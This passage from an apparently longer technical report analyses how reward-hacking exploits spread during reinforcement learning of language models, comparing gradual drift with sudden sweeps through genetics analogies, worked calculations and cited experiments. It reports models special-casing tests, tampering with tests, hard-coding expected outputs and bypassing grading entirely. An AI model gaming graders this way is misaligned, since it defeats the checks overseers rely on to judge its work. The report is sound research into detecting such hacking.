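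The published curves average over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look very different. Gao and colleagues give the best-of-$n$ answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers, the winner was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it was a description of a tornado (−0.34), which still won at 1,000. By 3,000 the winner was a bore hole (0.27), and by 30,000 it was a pothole (0.55). The proxy score never fell, while the gold score jumped up or down whenever a new answer won.

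Even a single prompt can produce a smooth rise and fall without any trait that comes in degrees. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses:

| Response | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under exponential reweighting, the good response first displaces the mediocre one, and average quality rises from 0.74 to about 0.86. The hack has a small advantage over the good response, so it then displaces the good response in a second sweep, and quality falls toward 0.4.

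By this report's own calculation, many such sweeps can add up to the best-of-$n$ parabola. Suppose each prompt has one all-or-nothing exploit, which gets a higher proxy score than any honest answer but lowers the true reward by $L$. The exploit's starting probability varies between prompts, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in five to one in a million. Best-of-$n$ selects the exploit whenever any of the $n$ answers contains it. Averaged over prompts, it selects the exploit 11% of the time at $n = 10$, 29% at $n = 100$ and 48% at $n = 1{,}000$.

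These shares are within about 4% of $d^2/12.2$. If selection among honest answers adds $\alpha d$, the average gain in true reward is therefore close to

$$\alpha d - \frac{L}{12.2}\,d^2$$

which again has the form $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. (A different upper limit on the exploits' starting probabilities would add a small constant.) A good fit to the parabola therefore cannot distinguish one trait drifting on every prompt from a different exploit taking over on each. To tell them apart, researchers would need to look at the responses themselves, prompt by prompt.

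An average rating can conceal that a discrete variant has come to dominate. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using language models as judges and a larger judge as the gold standard. In one run, the writer and the judge each had four billion parameters. Of the stories examined from the point in training with the highest gold rating, 94% opened with the same line, which the ratings gave no sign of. Raychev and colleagues checked the stories only at that point, so it is unclear whether the line spread suddenly or whether it helped the stories win.

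### When a few extreme responses dominate

Both accounts so far assume that very large errors in the proxy reward are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when such errors are more common. It treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows.

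Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, for $t$ above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one response in a billion. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses raises the average error by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of 0.013. If it instead produces errors above a million once in a million responses, the average rises by the same amount, and the divergence falls to 0.00003. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 1.1.

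Kwa and colleagues proved a general result: with heavy-tailed errors, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no divergence from the starting policy, but their true reward is no better than the starting policy's. A KL penalty therefore doesn't rule these policies out.

In this case, the typical response hardly changes, and the hack rate can shrink toward zero while the average proxy reward stays high, because each hack gets a higher proxy reward. This is neither a drift nor a sweep, and if onset is defined as the point when half of the rollouts hack, it would never occur. Training may never find such a policy, though, because a response that occurs once in a billion will almost never be sampled.

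Best-of-$n$ is less exposed because it can make a response at most $n$ times as probable as before, whereas the policy in the example made some responses a million times as probable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, studied tails that fall off as $e^{-t^\theta}$, where $\theta$ is 2 for a bell curve and below 1 for a heavy tail. The expected best of $n$ grows as $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. With $\theta = 1/2$, it rises 5.7-fold between $n = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, compared with 2.1-fold for a bell curve. This growth is still limited, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-$n$ avoids the severe failure possible under a KL penalty.

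Heavy tails are probably not the usual cause of overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward, at a divergence of more than 13.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the true reward has no upper bound and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Gao and colleagues instead saw the true reward decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. For example, suppose a proxy scores very good and very bad responses accurately but is very noisy on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mainly to mediocre responses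 that the proxy happens to overrate, and strong enough selection returns average quality to where it began.

The trait model has this kind of dependence, because the longest answers are poor and also get the most undeserved reward. It therefore produces a decline even without heavy-tailed errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) likewise finds that both the tail and the relation between error and goal matter. In one of its cases with heavy-tailed errors, the true goal falls toward zero faster when the tail is lighter.

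The extreme failure also needs a reward with no practical upper limit. A grader that rewards the share of tests passed cannot give more than full marks, so no single program can dominate the average in this way. An exploit can then raise the average substantially only by becoming common.

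## When partial credit still ends in a jump

In the same training run, a grader that gives partial credit can reward both special-casing and a rarer cheat that passes every test. Whether the run ends in a jump depends on how common each exploit is at the start and on how the training algorithm treats rare responses.

### Many routes to one trait

Population geneticists faced a similar question when looking for signs of recent human evolution. *The Genetics of Human Adaptation* (Pritchard, Pickrell and Coop, 2010) pointed out that people in the Himalayas and the Andes seem to have adapted to thin air within about 10,000 years, yet completed sweeps look rare. In one large dataset, only 13 protein-changing variants differed in frequency by more than 90 percentage points between Yoruba and East Asian people.

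Their explanation was that many traits change through modest shifts in the frequencies of many variants, as in the infinitesimal model. The variants then known to affect height each changed it by only 3 to 6 mm. If selection began to favour taller people, it would weaken once typical height reached the new optimum, and most variants would stop spreading before everyone carried them. But some traits, such as the ability to digest milk as an adult, depend mainly on one gene and show clear sweeps.

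Höllinger, Pennings and Hermisson (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation*, worked out when to expect each pattern. In their model, a population suddenly needs resistance to something, such as a new pathogen. A mutation at any one of $L$ genes makes an individual fully resistant, and further mutations add nothing, so the genes are alternative routes to the same trait. The outcome depends almost entirely on the background mutation rate,

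$$\Theta_{bg} = 2N\mu(L-1)$$

where $N$ is the population size, $\mu$ is the mutation rate per gene, and $L-1$ counts the genes that compete with the leading one. Below about 0.1, a single gene sweeps. Above about 100, many genes shift slightly. In between, several genes sweep partway and reach quite different frequencies. Even at a rate of 10, one gene usually leads, and more than half the population usually carries its variant.

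Chance early in the process decides which pattern appears. The first successful mutation multiplies exponentially, and its lead keeps growing unless others arise quickly. Stronger selection helps all these mutations equally, so it has almost no effect on the pattern. Only routes the population could do without count toward the rate, so Höllinger and colleagues had to replace $L-1$ with $L-2$ when full resistance required two mutations instead of one.

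Small shifts occurred over a much wider range when all the variants started at the same frequency, but unequal effects made sweeps more likely. The threshold of 100 is hard to reach, since it would take at least 1,000 interchangeable genes in fruit flies and 10,000 in humans at the mutation rates that Höllinger and colleagues consider plausible.

Milligan, Hayward and Sella (2025), in *When should adaptation arise from a polygenic response versus few large effect changes?*, put one variant with a large effect among many with small effects, then moved the trait's optimum. To take over, the large variant usually has to reach half the population before the average trait gets close to the new optimum. If the small variants bring the average there first, selection turns against the large one and eventually removes it. More background variation makes this loss more likely, because the average then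 moves faster. For human height, Milligan and colleagues estimate that the optimum would have to move by more than 30 standard deviations, or about two metres, before large variants could take over.

### What carries over to training

The genetic quantities have rough counterparts in training:

| In the genetic models | Closest counterpart in training | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Population size | Rollouts per training step | Rollouts leave no offspring; the updated policy writes the next batch |
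| Mutation rate per gene | Chance that a rollout contains a given exploit | Mutation rates stay fixed, while training changes this chance |
| Interchangeable genes | Exploits that earn the same reward | Special-cased tests add up, so one does not replace another |
| New optimum | Full marks | Overshooting an optimum lowers fitness, but no program can exceed full marks |

The thresholds of 0.1 and 100 therefore have no direct meaning for a training run. They also describe the genes behind resistance rather than resistance itself. In all three of Höllinger and colleagues' patterns, resistance spreads to 95% of the population, where their simulations stop. With 100 equally common variants, each would need a frequency of only about 3% for resistance to reach that level.

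This matters for hacking because developers care more about whether the model cheats than which cheat it uses. Suppose a policy has 100 ways to pass every test at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Under reweighting, they would behave like a single exploit with a probability of one in 10,000. The hack rate could jump from almost nothing to a half while no single cheat exceeded 0.5% of rollouts. Many routes make the change gradual only if each route earns part of the reward.

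Chance also matters less in idealized training. Exact reweighting has no sampling noise, so it resembles the later phase of Höllinger and colleagues' model, when the variants are common enough that chance no longer matters and the ratios between them stay fixed. The starting probabilities then determine the outcome. Real training samples a limited number of rollouts, so chance still has some effect on rare exploits.

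Because Milligan and colleagues' model has an optimum, selection removes a large exploit that arrives late. A grader that caps the score at full marks only stops favouring the exploit, so it stays at whatever share it has reached.

### Two exploits in one run

A harder version of the ten-test example can show both exploits. The model's honest programs now pass none of the tests. A program earns 0.1 for each test it special-cases, and it initially special-cases each test with an independent probability of 0.2. A large cheat that passes all ten tests initially appears in one rollout in 10,000. The calculation is this report's own and assumes exact reweighting, with $\beta$ again measuring how much selection the policy has undergone.

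Let $u$ be the share of rollouts with the large cheat, and let $c$ be the probability that any other program special-cases a given test. A program that special-cases all ten tests also gets full marks. Reweighting keeps the ratio between equally rewarded types constant, so the ratio of $u$ to $(1-u)c^{10}$ never changes. This gives

$$\frac{u}{1-u} = \frac{u_0}{1-u_0}\left(\frac{c}{c_0}\right)^{10}$$

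where $u_0$ and $c_0$ are the starting values. When $c$ has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, the last factor is $2.5^{10}$, or about 9,500. That is almost exactly enough to bring the large cheat from one in 10,000 to even odds.

| $\beta$ | Probability of each single-test cheat, among other programs | Share with the large cheat | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.01% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.4% | 0.29 |
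| 10 | 0.40 | 10% | 0.47 |
| 14 | 0.50 | 51% | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 93% | 0.97 |

Up to $\beta = 5$, nearly all the increase in reward comes from programs that special-case a few more tests. The large cheat takes over between about $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 19$. Someone who watched only the first part of the run would see a slow, steady drift and might expect it to continue.

The drift slows the sweep a little because the large cheat's advantage over other programs, $1-c$, falls from 0.8 at the start to 0.5 at the halfway point. If the single-test cheats had stayed at 0.2, the large cheat would have reached half of rollouts at $\beta = 11.5$ instead of 14. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation would change how much selection each step applies, but on a single problem with very large groups it would not change the order of events.

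### When the jump comes too late

A rarer large cheat arrives later, when the single-test cheats have already collected more of the reward:

| Large cheat starts in one rollout in | Reaches half at $\beta$ of | Probability of each single-test cheat by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 19 | 0.63 |
| 1 million | 27 | 0.80 |
| 10 million | never; levels off at 49% | approaches 1 |

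In the one-in-a-million case, programs without the large cheat already earn 0.8 on average when the large cheat appears in half of rollouts, so replacing one of them with a program that contains it adds only another 0.2 on average. If training stopped at $\beta = 14$, only 1% of rollouts would contain the large cheat.

In the last row, programs that special-case all ten tests start with a probability of $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. The ratio between these programs and the large cheat never changes, so the large cheat can end up more common than them only if it starts out more common.

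How common the small cheats are at the start matters as much as how rare the large one is. If the large cheat still starts at one in 10,000 but each special case starts at 1% instead of 20%, the large cheat reaches half of rollouts at $\beta = 9.4$, when each special case has risen only to 2.5%. This is almost a pure sweep, although the grader gives the same partial credit. If each special case starts at 50%, the large cheat never exceeds 9% of rollouts.

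The number of tests left to cheat on also matters a lot. The original version of the example left only six. With the other numbers unchanged, the large cheat would not reach half of rollouts until $\beta = 39$, when other programs already earn 0.96, and it would level off at 61%. A KL penalty with *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient of 0.04 corresponds to a final $\beta$ of 25 if rewards are not standardized. At that point the large cheat would make up 98% of rollouts on the harder problem and 22% on the original one. A model could therefore jump on hard problems while still drifting on easier ones.

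Shang and colleagues proved a related result for exact gradient training of a simplified policy. If a wrong reward applies only to responses that are rare enough at the start, it hardly changes the policy during a run of a given length. But the starting probability that counts as rare enough shrinks exponentially with the length of the run, so the result may guarantee that an exploit is harmless in a short run but not in a much longer one.

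### Stuck on a mediocre score

Under exact reweighting, the highest-scoring response never loses probability. But ordinary policy gradients can first move toward a more common response with a lower score, as in the earlier three-option experiment. In April 2026, Shang and colleagues showed how long the resulting delay can be. In their basic case, each response has its own logit, which rises at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage.

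One of Shang and colleagues' simulations had five possible responses. The best earned a reward of 1, a mediocre one earned 0.8, and the other three earned −1. The best started with a probability of 5% and the mediocre one with 50%, which made the average reward zero, so the best response's logit initially rose at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The policy concentrated on the mediocre response and stalled there, because the gradient nearly vanishes once almost every rollout earns the same score. When they cut the mediocre response's reward to −1, the policy went straight to the best one. The same happened when they estimated the gradients from samples.

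They proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. If its starting probability is $\pi_0$, the time to reach it grows at least as fast as $\pi_0^{-14/13}$ when the mediocre response keeps its reward, and at most as fast as $\pi_0^{-1}$ when it does not. Because these exponents are close, making the best response 10,000 times rarer guarantees only about a twofold increase in the ratio between the two times, although the true increase could be larger. The proof therefore does not by itself show that the mediocre reward accounts for most of the wait.

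A program that special-cases some of the tests would naturally be the theorem's mediocre response, and the large cheat its best-scoring one. This is an inference, since Shang and colleagues did not test the theorem on exploits. But the harder ten-test problem gives a similar result under the plain gradient. Suppose the policy has one logit for the large cheat and one for each single-test cheat. By this report's own calculation, when each single-test cheat has risen from 20% to 99%, the large cheat has risen only from 0.0100% to 0.0101%. Under exact reweighting, nearly every rollout would have used the large cheat long before then.

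So the same grader and starting policy can produce a sweep under one update rule and a permanent drift under another. Real training probably falls between the two, as the waits for Prime Intellect's rarer keywords did. The stall would also be a poor safeguard, because a policy that stalls before the large cheat already special-cases nearly every test.

Partial exploits can keep a policy from learning honest solutions in the same way. Shang and colleagues proved that a bad response with a mediocre proxy reward can delay learning the best response, even if the bad response never becomes the highest-scoring option. The delayed response could be a correct program that the model rarely writes.

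Spillover between similar responses can weaken or strengthen the trap. If the mediocre and best responses have similar features, the mediocre reward need not delay the policy from reaching the best response. If they are extremely similar, the policy may even need the mediocre reward to get there. If their features point in opposite directions, the delay gets longer, and the policy may never reach the best response.

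For exploits, this suggests that partial credit should lead a policy from five special-cased tests to six, since those programs are nearly the same. It would do much less to lead the policy to a cheat that interferes with the grading, which looks quite different. Looking up every answer in the test file is closer to special-casing, so drift toward special-casing might make that cheat more common. If this spillover multiplied the odds of a one-in-100,000 cheat by ten early in training, the jump would come earlier, with the cheat reaching half of rollouts at $\beta = 14$ instead of 19.

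### When half marks help and when they hurt

Shang and colleagues also tested partial credit on real language models. They took 4,000 prompts and added the same two instructions to each, one of which was to start the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and nothing otherwise. They trained Qwen3-1.7B using GRPO for 1,000 steps.

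When the model was much more likely to follow one instruction than the other at the start, partial credit could leave it following only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When it was about equally likely to follow either instruction at the start, both rewards tended to work well. Shang and colleagues found the same pattern in models from two other families.

In the uneven case, the all-or-nothing reward worked in only about half of the runs with Qwen3-1.7B. In the other runs, the model learned neither instruction because it too rarely produced a response that followed both. Fixing the random seed did not remove this variation because the processors do not give exactly repeatable results.

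In other uneven pairs, partial credit taught the model both instructions quickly. The all-or-nothing reward also worked for some of these pairs but failed for others, often because the model almost never followed both instructions at first. Shang and colleagues also cite earlier work on tasks that a model almost never solved at the start, where beginning with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing rewards worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

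These tests show that the stall can happen in a real model, but not how often, because Shang and colleagues tried several pairs of instructions and reported ones that showed representative behaviour. Starting probabilities cannot fully explain the stall, because some uneven pairs stalled and others did not. The instructions may have been easier to combine in some pairs than in others, which would fit the theory about similarity.

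If exploits behave like these instructions, partial credit can either help or hinder a policy in learning a hack that needs two parts. When the parts are compatible, the policy can learn a complete hack that it would never have found under all-or-nothing grading. When one part is much easier, the policy may learn only that part, whereas all-or-nothing grading would produce the complete hack in some runs and no hack in others. Nobody appears to have run this comparison with exploits.

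### One exploit in place of many

An exploit that works on every problem in a training set has an advantage that isn't visible from any single problem. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two openly available models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks with flawed grading. They wanted the models to learn many different hacks, so they varied how the tests worked in one set of tasks, intending that no single hack would succeed on all of them.

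Both models found an all-or-nothing exploit. Yudelson and Ivanov had expected GPT-OSS to reason about how to get around each task's tests, but it learned a general trick that bypassed the testing altogether. That single trick could replace the many separate exploits they had designed.

However, the general exploit did not become dominant. GPT-OSS more often tampered with the tests or their data, or found the expected outputs and returned them. Kimi most often hard-coded the expected outputs. Yudelson and Ivanov think the general exploit might have become dominant with longer training. Their results show that a model can find such an exploit during ordinary reinforcement learning, but not whether it would have spread suddenly.

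Shared parameters are a reason to expect a general exploit to gain on specialized ones. Suppose a training set has 20 kinds of task in equal numbers, each with its own special hack that appears in 1% of rollouts on that kind. A general hack earns the same reward and appears in 0.1% of rollouts on every kind. If the policy has a separate logit for each special hack and one shared logit for the general hack, each special hack's plain gradient comes from only a twentieth of the tasks. That gradient is proportional to 1% divided by 20, or 0.05%, compared with 0.1% for the general hack. The general hack's logit therefore rises twice as fast, even though each special hack starts out ten times as common on its own kind of task.

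In this report's simplified policy, a general hack gains on the special ones whenever its probability exceeds a special hack's probability divided by the number of kinds of task. More varied grading lowers that threshold, which strengthens any general hack that remains, but variety can still help if it makes a general hack impossible or extremely rare. The special hacks in Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks were probably not so separate, since tampering with tests or returning expected outputs works on many kinds of task. That would have given them some of the same advantage, and may be one reason the general exploit had not displaced them by the end of training.

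## How a smooth shift can look like a sudden onset

The hack rate can jump even when no single cheat has taken over. Researchers usually class each response as a hack or not, so they have to set a threshold for exploits that come in degrees. Suppose a program counts as a hack once it special-cases five tests. The average number of special-cased tests can rise from zero to three with little effect on the hack rate, but as it keeps rising, most programs can cross the threshold fairly quickly. Geneticists worked out the same arithmetic long ago for traits such as the number of toes and for diseases.

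### Liability and thresholds

In 1934 Sewall Wright tried to explain why some guinea pigs grow an extra toe. An animal either has the toe or doesn't, but the share of animals with it varied between inbred strains, and even animals within a strain differed despite being nearly identical genetically. Wright proposed that some unseen quantity varies continuously and that the toe appears only when this quantity passes a threshold. According to the review *How do stochastic processes and genetic threshold effects explain incomplete penetrance*, he attributed the differences within a strain mostly to the environment, such as an animal's position in the womb, and partly to chance. Rollouts from one policy resemble animals from one strain, since they share all their parameters and differ only through random sampling.

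Dempster and Lerner (1950), in *Heritability of Threshold Characters*, showed breeders how to convert a heritability estimated from yes-or-no data into one for the underlying quantity. Falconer (1965), in *The inheritance of liability to certain diseases*, applied the idea to human illness and called the underlying quantity liability. In one illustration, 5% of a population has a disease, which puts the average liability 1.6 standard deviations below the threshold. Among the patients' relatives, 20% have it, which puts their average 0.8 below. A shift of 0.8 standard deviations therefore quadruples the proportion of people with the disease.

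Selection on a yes-or-no trait can shift liability a long way. *Selective breeding modifies mef2ca mutant incomplete penetrance* describes zebrafish strains selected for high or low rates of a misplaced bone, which a fish either has or lacks. The strains ended up 2.6 standard deviations apart in liability, about the distance between rates of 10% and 90%.

Falconer's method assumes that liability has the same variance in both groups. It also doesn't apply to diseases determined by a single major gene, because liability then falls into separate clusters. An all-or-nothing cheat is like such a gene, so the threshold model describes only graded exploits.

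### A steady drift past a cut-off

Suppose a trait follows a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a response counts as a hack if its trait exceeds $T$. Then

$$\text{hack rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m - T}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Let the mean rise at a constant speed from three standard deviations below the cut-off to three above it, over 300 training steps. The hack rate is 10% when the mean is 1.28 standard deviations below the cut-off and 90% when it is 1.28 above. At 0.02 standard deviations per step, that takes about 128 steps.

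The table compares this drift with a replicator sweep that starts at 0.6% and reaches half of rollouts at the same step. The comparison is this report's own calculation.

| Training step | Mean, in standard deviations from the cut-off | Hack rate, drift | Hack rate, sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 50 | −2 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 100 | −1 | 15.9% | 15.4% |
| 150 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | +1 | 84.1% | 84.6% |
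| 250 | +2 | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| 300 | +3 | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The drift and sweep curves are never more than one percentage point apart. With 128 rollouts per step, the sampling error near the middle is over four points, so nobody could tell them apart by eye. They differ more in relative terms at the start, where the drift multiplies the hack rate by 17 in 50 steps and the sweep multiplies it by 5, but measuring a rate of 0.1% takes thousands of rollouts. A sweep under the plain gradient is easier to recognize because its log-odds hardly move at first and then speed up, while those of a steady drift rise fastest at the beginning.

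The onset depends on the cut-off for counting a program as a hack. In the earlier example, a program can special-case six tests and starts with a 1% chance of special-casing each. In the same run, the hack rate reaches one half at $\beta \approx 25$ if one special case is enough to count as a hack, but at $\beta \approx 67$ if all six are necessary. Published definitions of onset also vary. Deng and colleagues use a hack rate of one half, while *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* requires both a reward gap and a measure of the shortcut to pass set levels.

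Even the order in which models appear to acquire skills can depend on the cut-off used to decide when a skill has been acquired. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared this order across models during pretraining, the initial training on text. The average correlation between models was 0.86 when the cut-off was a fixed accuracy of 0.5, but 0.53 when it was half of each model's best score.

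All this assumes that only the researchers' analysis uses the cut-off. If the grader uses it too, rewarding only responses above $T$, exact reweighting multiplies the odds of all those responses by the same factor. Their combined share then follows the replicator curve, so the jump is a real sweep.

### The argument over emergent abilities

The same problem came up in a debate about what larger language models can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected tasks on which models performed at about chance level until they reached some critical scale, then did much better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, and the answer counts only if all $L$ tokens are right. If the errors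 are independent,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

A steady gain in per-token accuracy $p$ looks like a late surge in accuracy on the whole answer. With five tokens, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts whole-answer accuracy from 3% to 17%, and raising $p$ from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts it to 59%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric can make smooth improvement look sudden, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth improvements. With more test questions, small models that had seemed to fail completely proved slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large benchmark, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple choice.

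They also deliberately produced a jump, using networks that compress and rebuild images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose sharply. This fits the threshold model, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same formula for benchmarks in general, as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a threshold.

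Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that every jump was an illusion, and later work found some that remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models. On four harder benchmarks, including school maths problems and exam questions, performance stayed at chance until the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell to about 2.2. For the two exam benchmarks, they also measured the probability of the correct answer, which is continuous, and found the same turning point. Performance climbed gradually after that point, so the results are evidence of a delayed start more than of a sudden jump.

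Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found something closer to a discrete variant. They reset the upper layers of a half-billion-parameter model with 80 different random seeds and retrained each version on data that included some multiple-choice questions. When these questions made up 10% of the data, the models fell into two clusters. One could not follow the answer format and scored near zero, and the other scored at least as well as guessing. Both clusters remained when the researchers measured a continuous loss instead of accuracy. In separate addition experiments, a model's chance of landing in the better cluster mostly rose gradually with size, while the most common result jumped.

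Jumps also occur within single training runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen et al., 2026) tracked the probability of the correct next token in models with 14 to 410 million parameters. On tasks such as repeating a pattern, the probability stayed very small and then rose sharply between two saved checkpoints, at a different time for each seed. Attention patterns determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, and copying a few of them from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it recovered most of the gain. However, most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so a rise lasting several hundred steps would also have looked abrupt.

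These results come from pretraining, but *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports sudden transitions in reinforcement learning, using models of up to 85 million parameters in a synthetic world. With fewer than about 35 successful groups of rollouts, training only sharpened what the model already tended to do, while with more, the model discovered the rewarded action and applied it across different rules. The threshold is specific to that world and training recipe, but the result suggests that some jumps in a hack rate would remain even with a smoother metric.

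### Steps, divergence or model size

The scale of the horizontal axis also affects how abrupt a change looks. In the 300-step drift, the rise from 10% to 90% takes up 43% of a linear axis but 16% of a logarithmic axis running from 1 to 300. Charts of performance against model size usually plot size on a logarithmic scale.

KL divergence can make a sudden change look gentle. Suppose an all-or-nothing exploit starts at $p_0 = 0.1\%$ and nothing else about the policy changes. The divergence then depends only on the exploit's share $p$:

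$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

The divergence is 0.37 when the exploit is in 10% of rollouts, 5.89 at 90% and 6.91 at the end. The rise from 10% to 90%, which is abrupt in time under the plain gradient, takes up 80% of the divergence axis. The curve is identical for all three update rules because it doesn't include time. Overoptimization curves plotted against divergence therefore can't show how suddenly a policy changed during training.

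A drift also looks different when plotted against divergence instead of steps. Its divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, so the hack rate reaches 50% a quarter of the way along the axis instead of halfway, and most of the early stretch with little hacking disappears.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied model size, which is further removed from training time. They trained agents in four simulated environments with nine flawed proxy rewards. With four of these rewards, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. In one case, the agent controlled cars joining a highway, and the proxy reward was average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the traffic slightly, while those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the highway moving but made the average commute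 longer.

Each point on such a chart is a different network at the end of its training, so a jump between sizes is not direct evidence that any one run jumps. Suppose larger networks drift faster. After the same number of steps, the mean might be one standard deviation below the cut-off in one network and one above it in a network ten times the size. Their hack rates would be 16% and 84%, although both had drifted steadily. Pan and colleagues varied the number of training steps only in an Atari game. The true reward in that game first rose with the proxy and then fell, and they list no sharp transition for that proxy.

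A sudden onset can also look smooth. If each run jumps at a random time, as in Baherwani and colleagues' models, the average over many runs rises smoothly.

### Telling a drift from a sweep

Falconer could not observe liability and had to infer it from the number of cases. Researchers studying a graded exploit can usually measure the trait directly, by counting special-cased tests or the words in an answer, and three measurements help to separate the two pictures:

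| Measurement | Steady drift | Sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the trait on one prompt | One hump that moves | Two humps, one growing as the other shrinks |
| Variance of the trait | Roughly constant | Peaks midway |
| Average of the trait early in training | Moves from the first step | Waits for a time that depends on the starting frequency |

Each histogram of scores has to come from a single prompt. If a model has drifted on easy problems but not yet on hard ones, pooling their scores produces two humps even if no exploit has spread suddenly. A sudden spread can also leave a single hump, because an equal mixture of two bell curves with the same width has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. If honest scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a cheat that adds 0.6 to the score would produce a second hump, but one that adds 0.3 would not. Zhao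 and colleagues found humps across separate training runs, which doesn't show that the responses within any one run fall into two groups.

Some traits, such as answer length, can change through both a sweep and a drift. Suppose a model answers either in a short paragraph or in a long template with headings. Average length rises if the template spreads, which is a sweep, and also if answers in each format get longer, which is a drift. To tell these apart, researchers would have to track the template's share of answers and the average length within each format separately.

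The variance of the trait can differ from the variance of the yes-or-no verdict. The verdict's variance peaks when half of rollouts are hacks, whether the exploit spread gradually or suddenly. A peak like the one in Prime Intellect's hidden bonus is therefore informative only if the exploit is all-or-nothing, as the planted keyword was.

Even the variance of the trait can peak midway through a drift, as it does when each of six special cases starts at 1%. The height of the peak still helps distinguish a drift from a sudden spread. The peak is 1.5 in that example, but it would be 9 if a single cheat handled all six tests at once.

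Early movement is the most useful measurement in practice because it doesn't require waiting for the hack rate to rise. In the 300-step drift, the mean moves 0.02 standard deviations per step. With 128 rollouts and a well-measured starting mean, the total shift exceeds two standard errors after about nine steps. The hack rate is still about 0.2% at that point and doesn't reach 10% until step 86.

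A wait before hacking rises does not reliably distinguish a sweep from a drift, because a graded exploit that starts with very little variation also waits, and an all-or-nothing exploit that starts common spreads almost at once. A link between starting frequency and waiting time does not prove a sweep either, because drifts show one too. If a drift moving at the same speed starts five standard deviations below the cut-off instead of three, the initial hack rate falls from about one in 740 to one in 3.5 million, and the wait until half of responses are hacks grows from 150 steps to 250, or 1.7 times as long. The same change in starting frequency would make the wait 2.3 times as long for a sweep under the replicator and nearly 5,000 times as long under the plain gradient. Comparing waits at different starting frequencies therefore easily distinguishes a drift from a plain-gradient sweep, but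 distinguishes it from a replicator sweep only if the waits are measured precisely.

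## Evidence from rubrics and model judges

Rubrics give partial credit item by item, so they are a good place to look for drift. Two experiments from 2026 tracked how models hacked such graders during training. In one, wrongly awarded credit built up over hundreds of steps. In the other, planted exploits mostly took over within a hundred steps of onset. The theory predicts this contrast, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Measurements of length and flattery at successive checkpoints are more direct evidence of drift.

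### Wrong credit under a weak verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, with about 26 criteria on average in a sample of 500 questions. The reward was the weighted share of criteria accepted by a language model called the training verifier:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

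Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. A typical criterion was therefore worth about 0.04.

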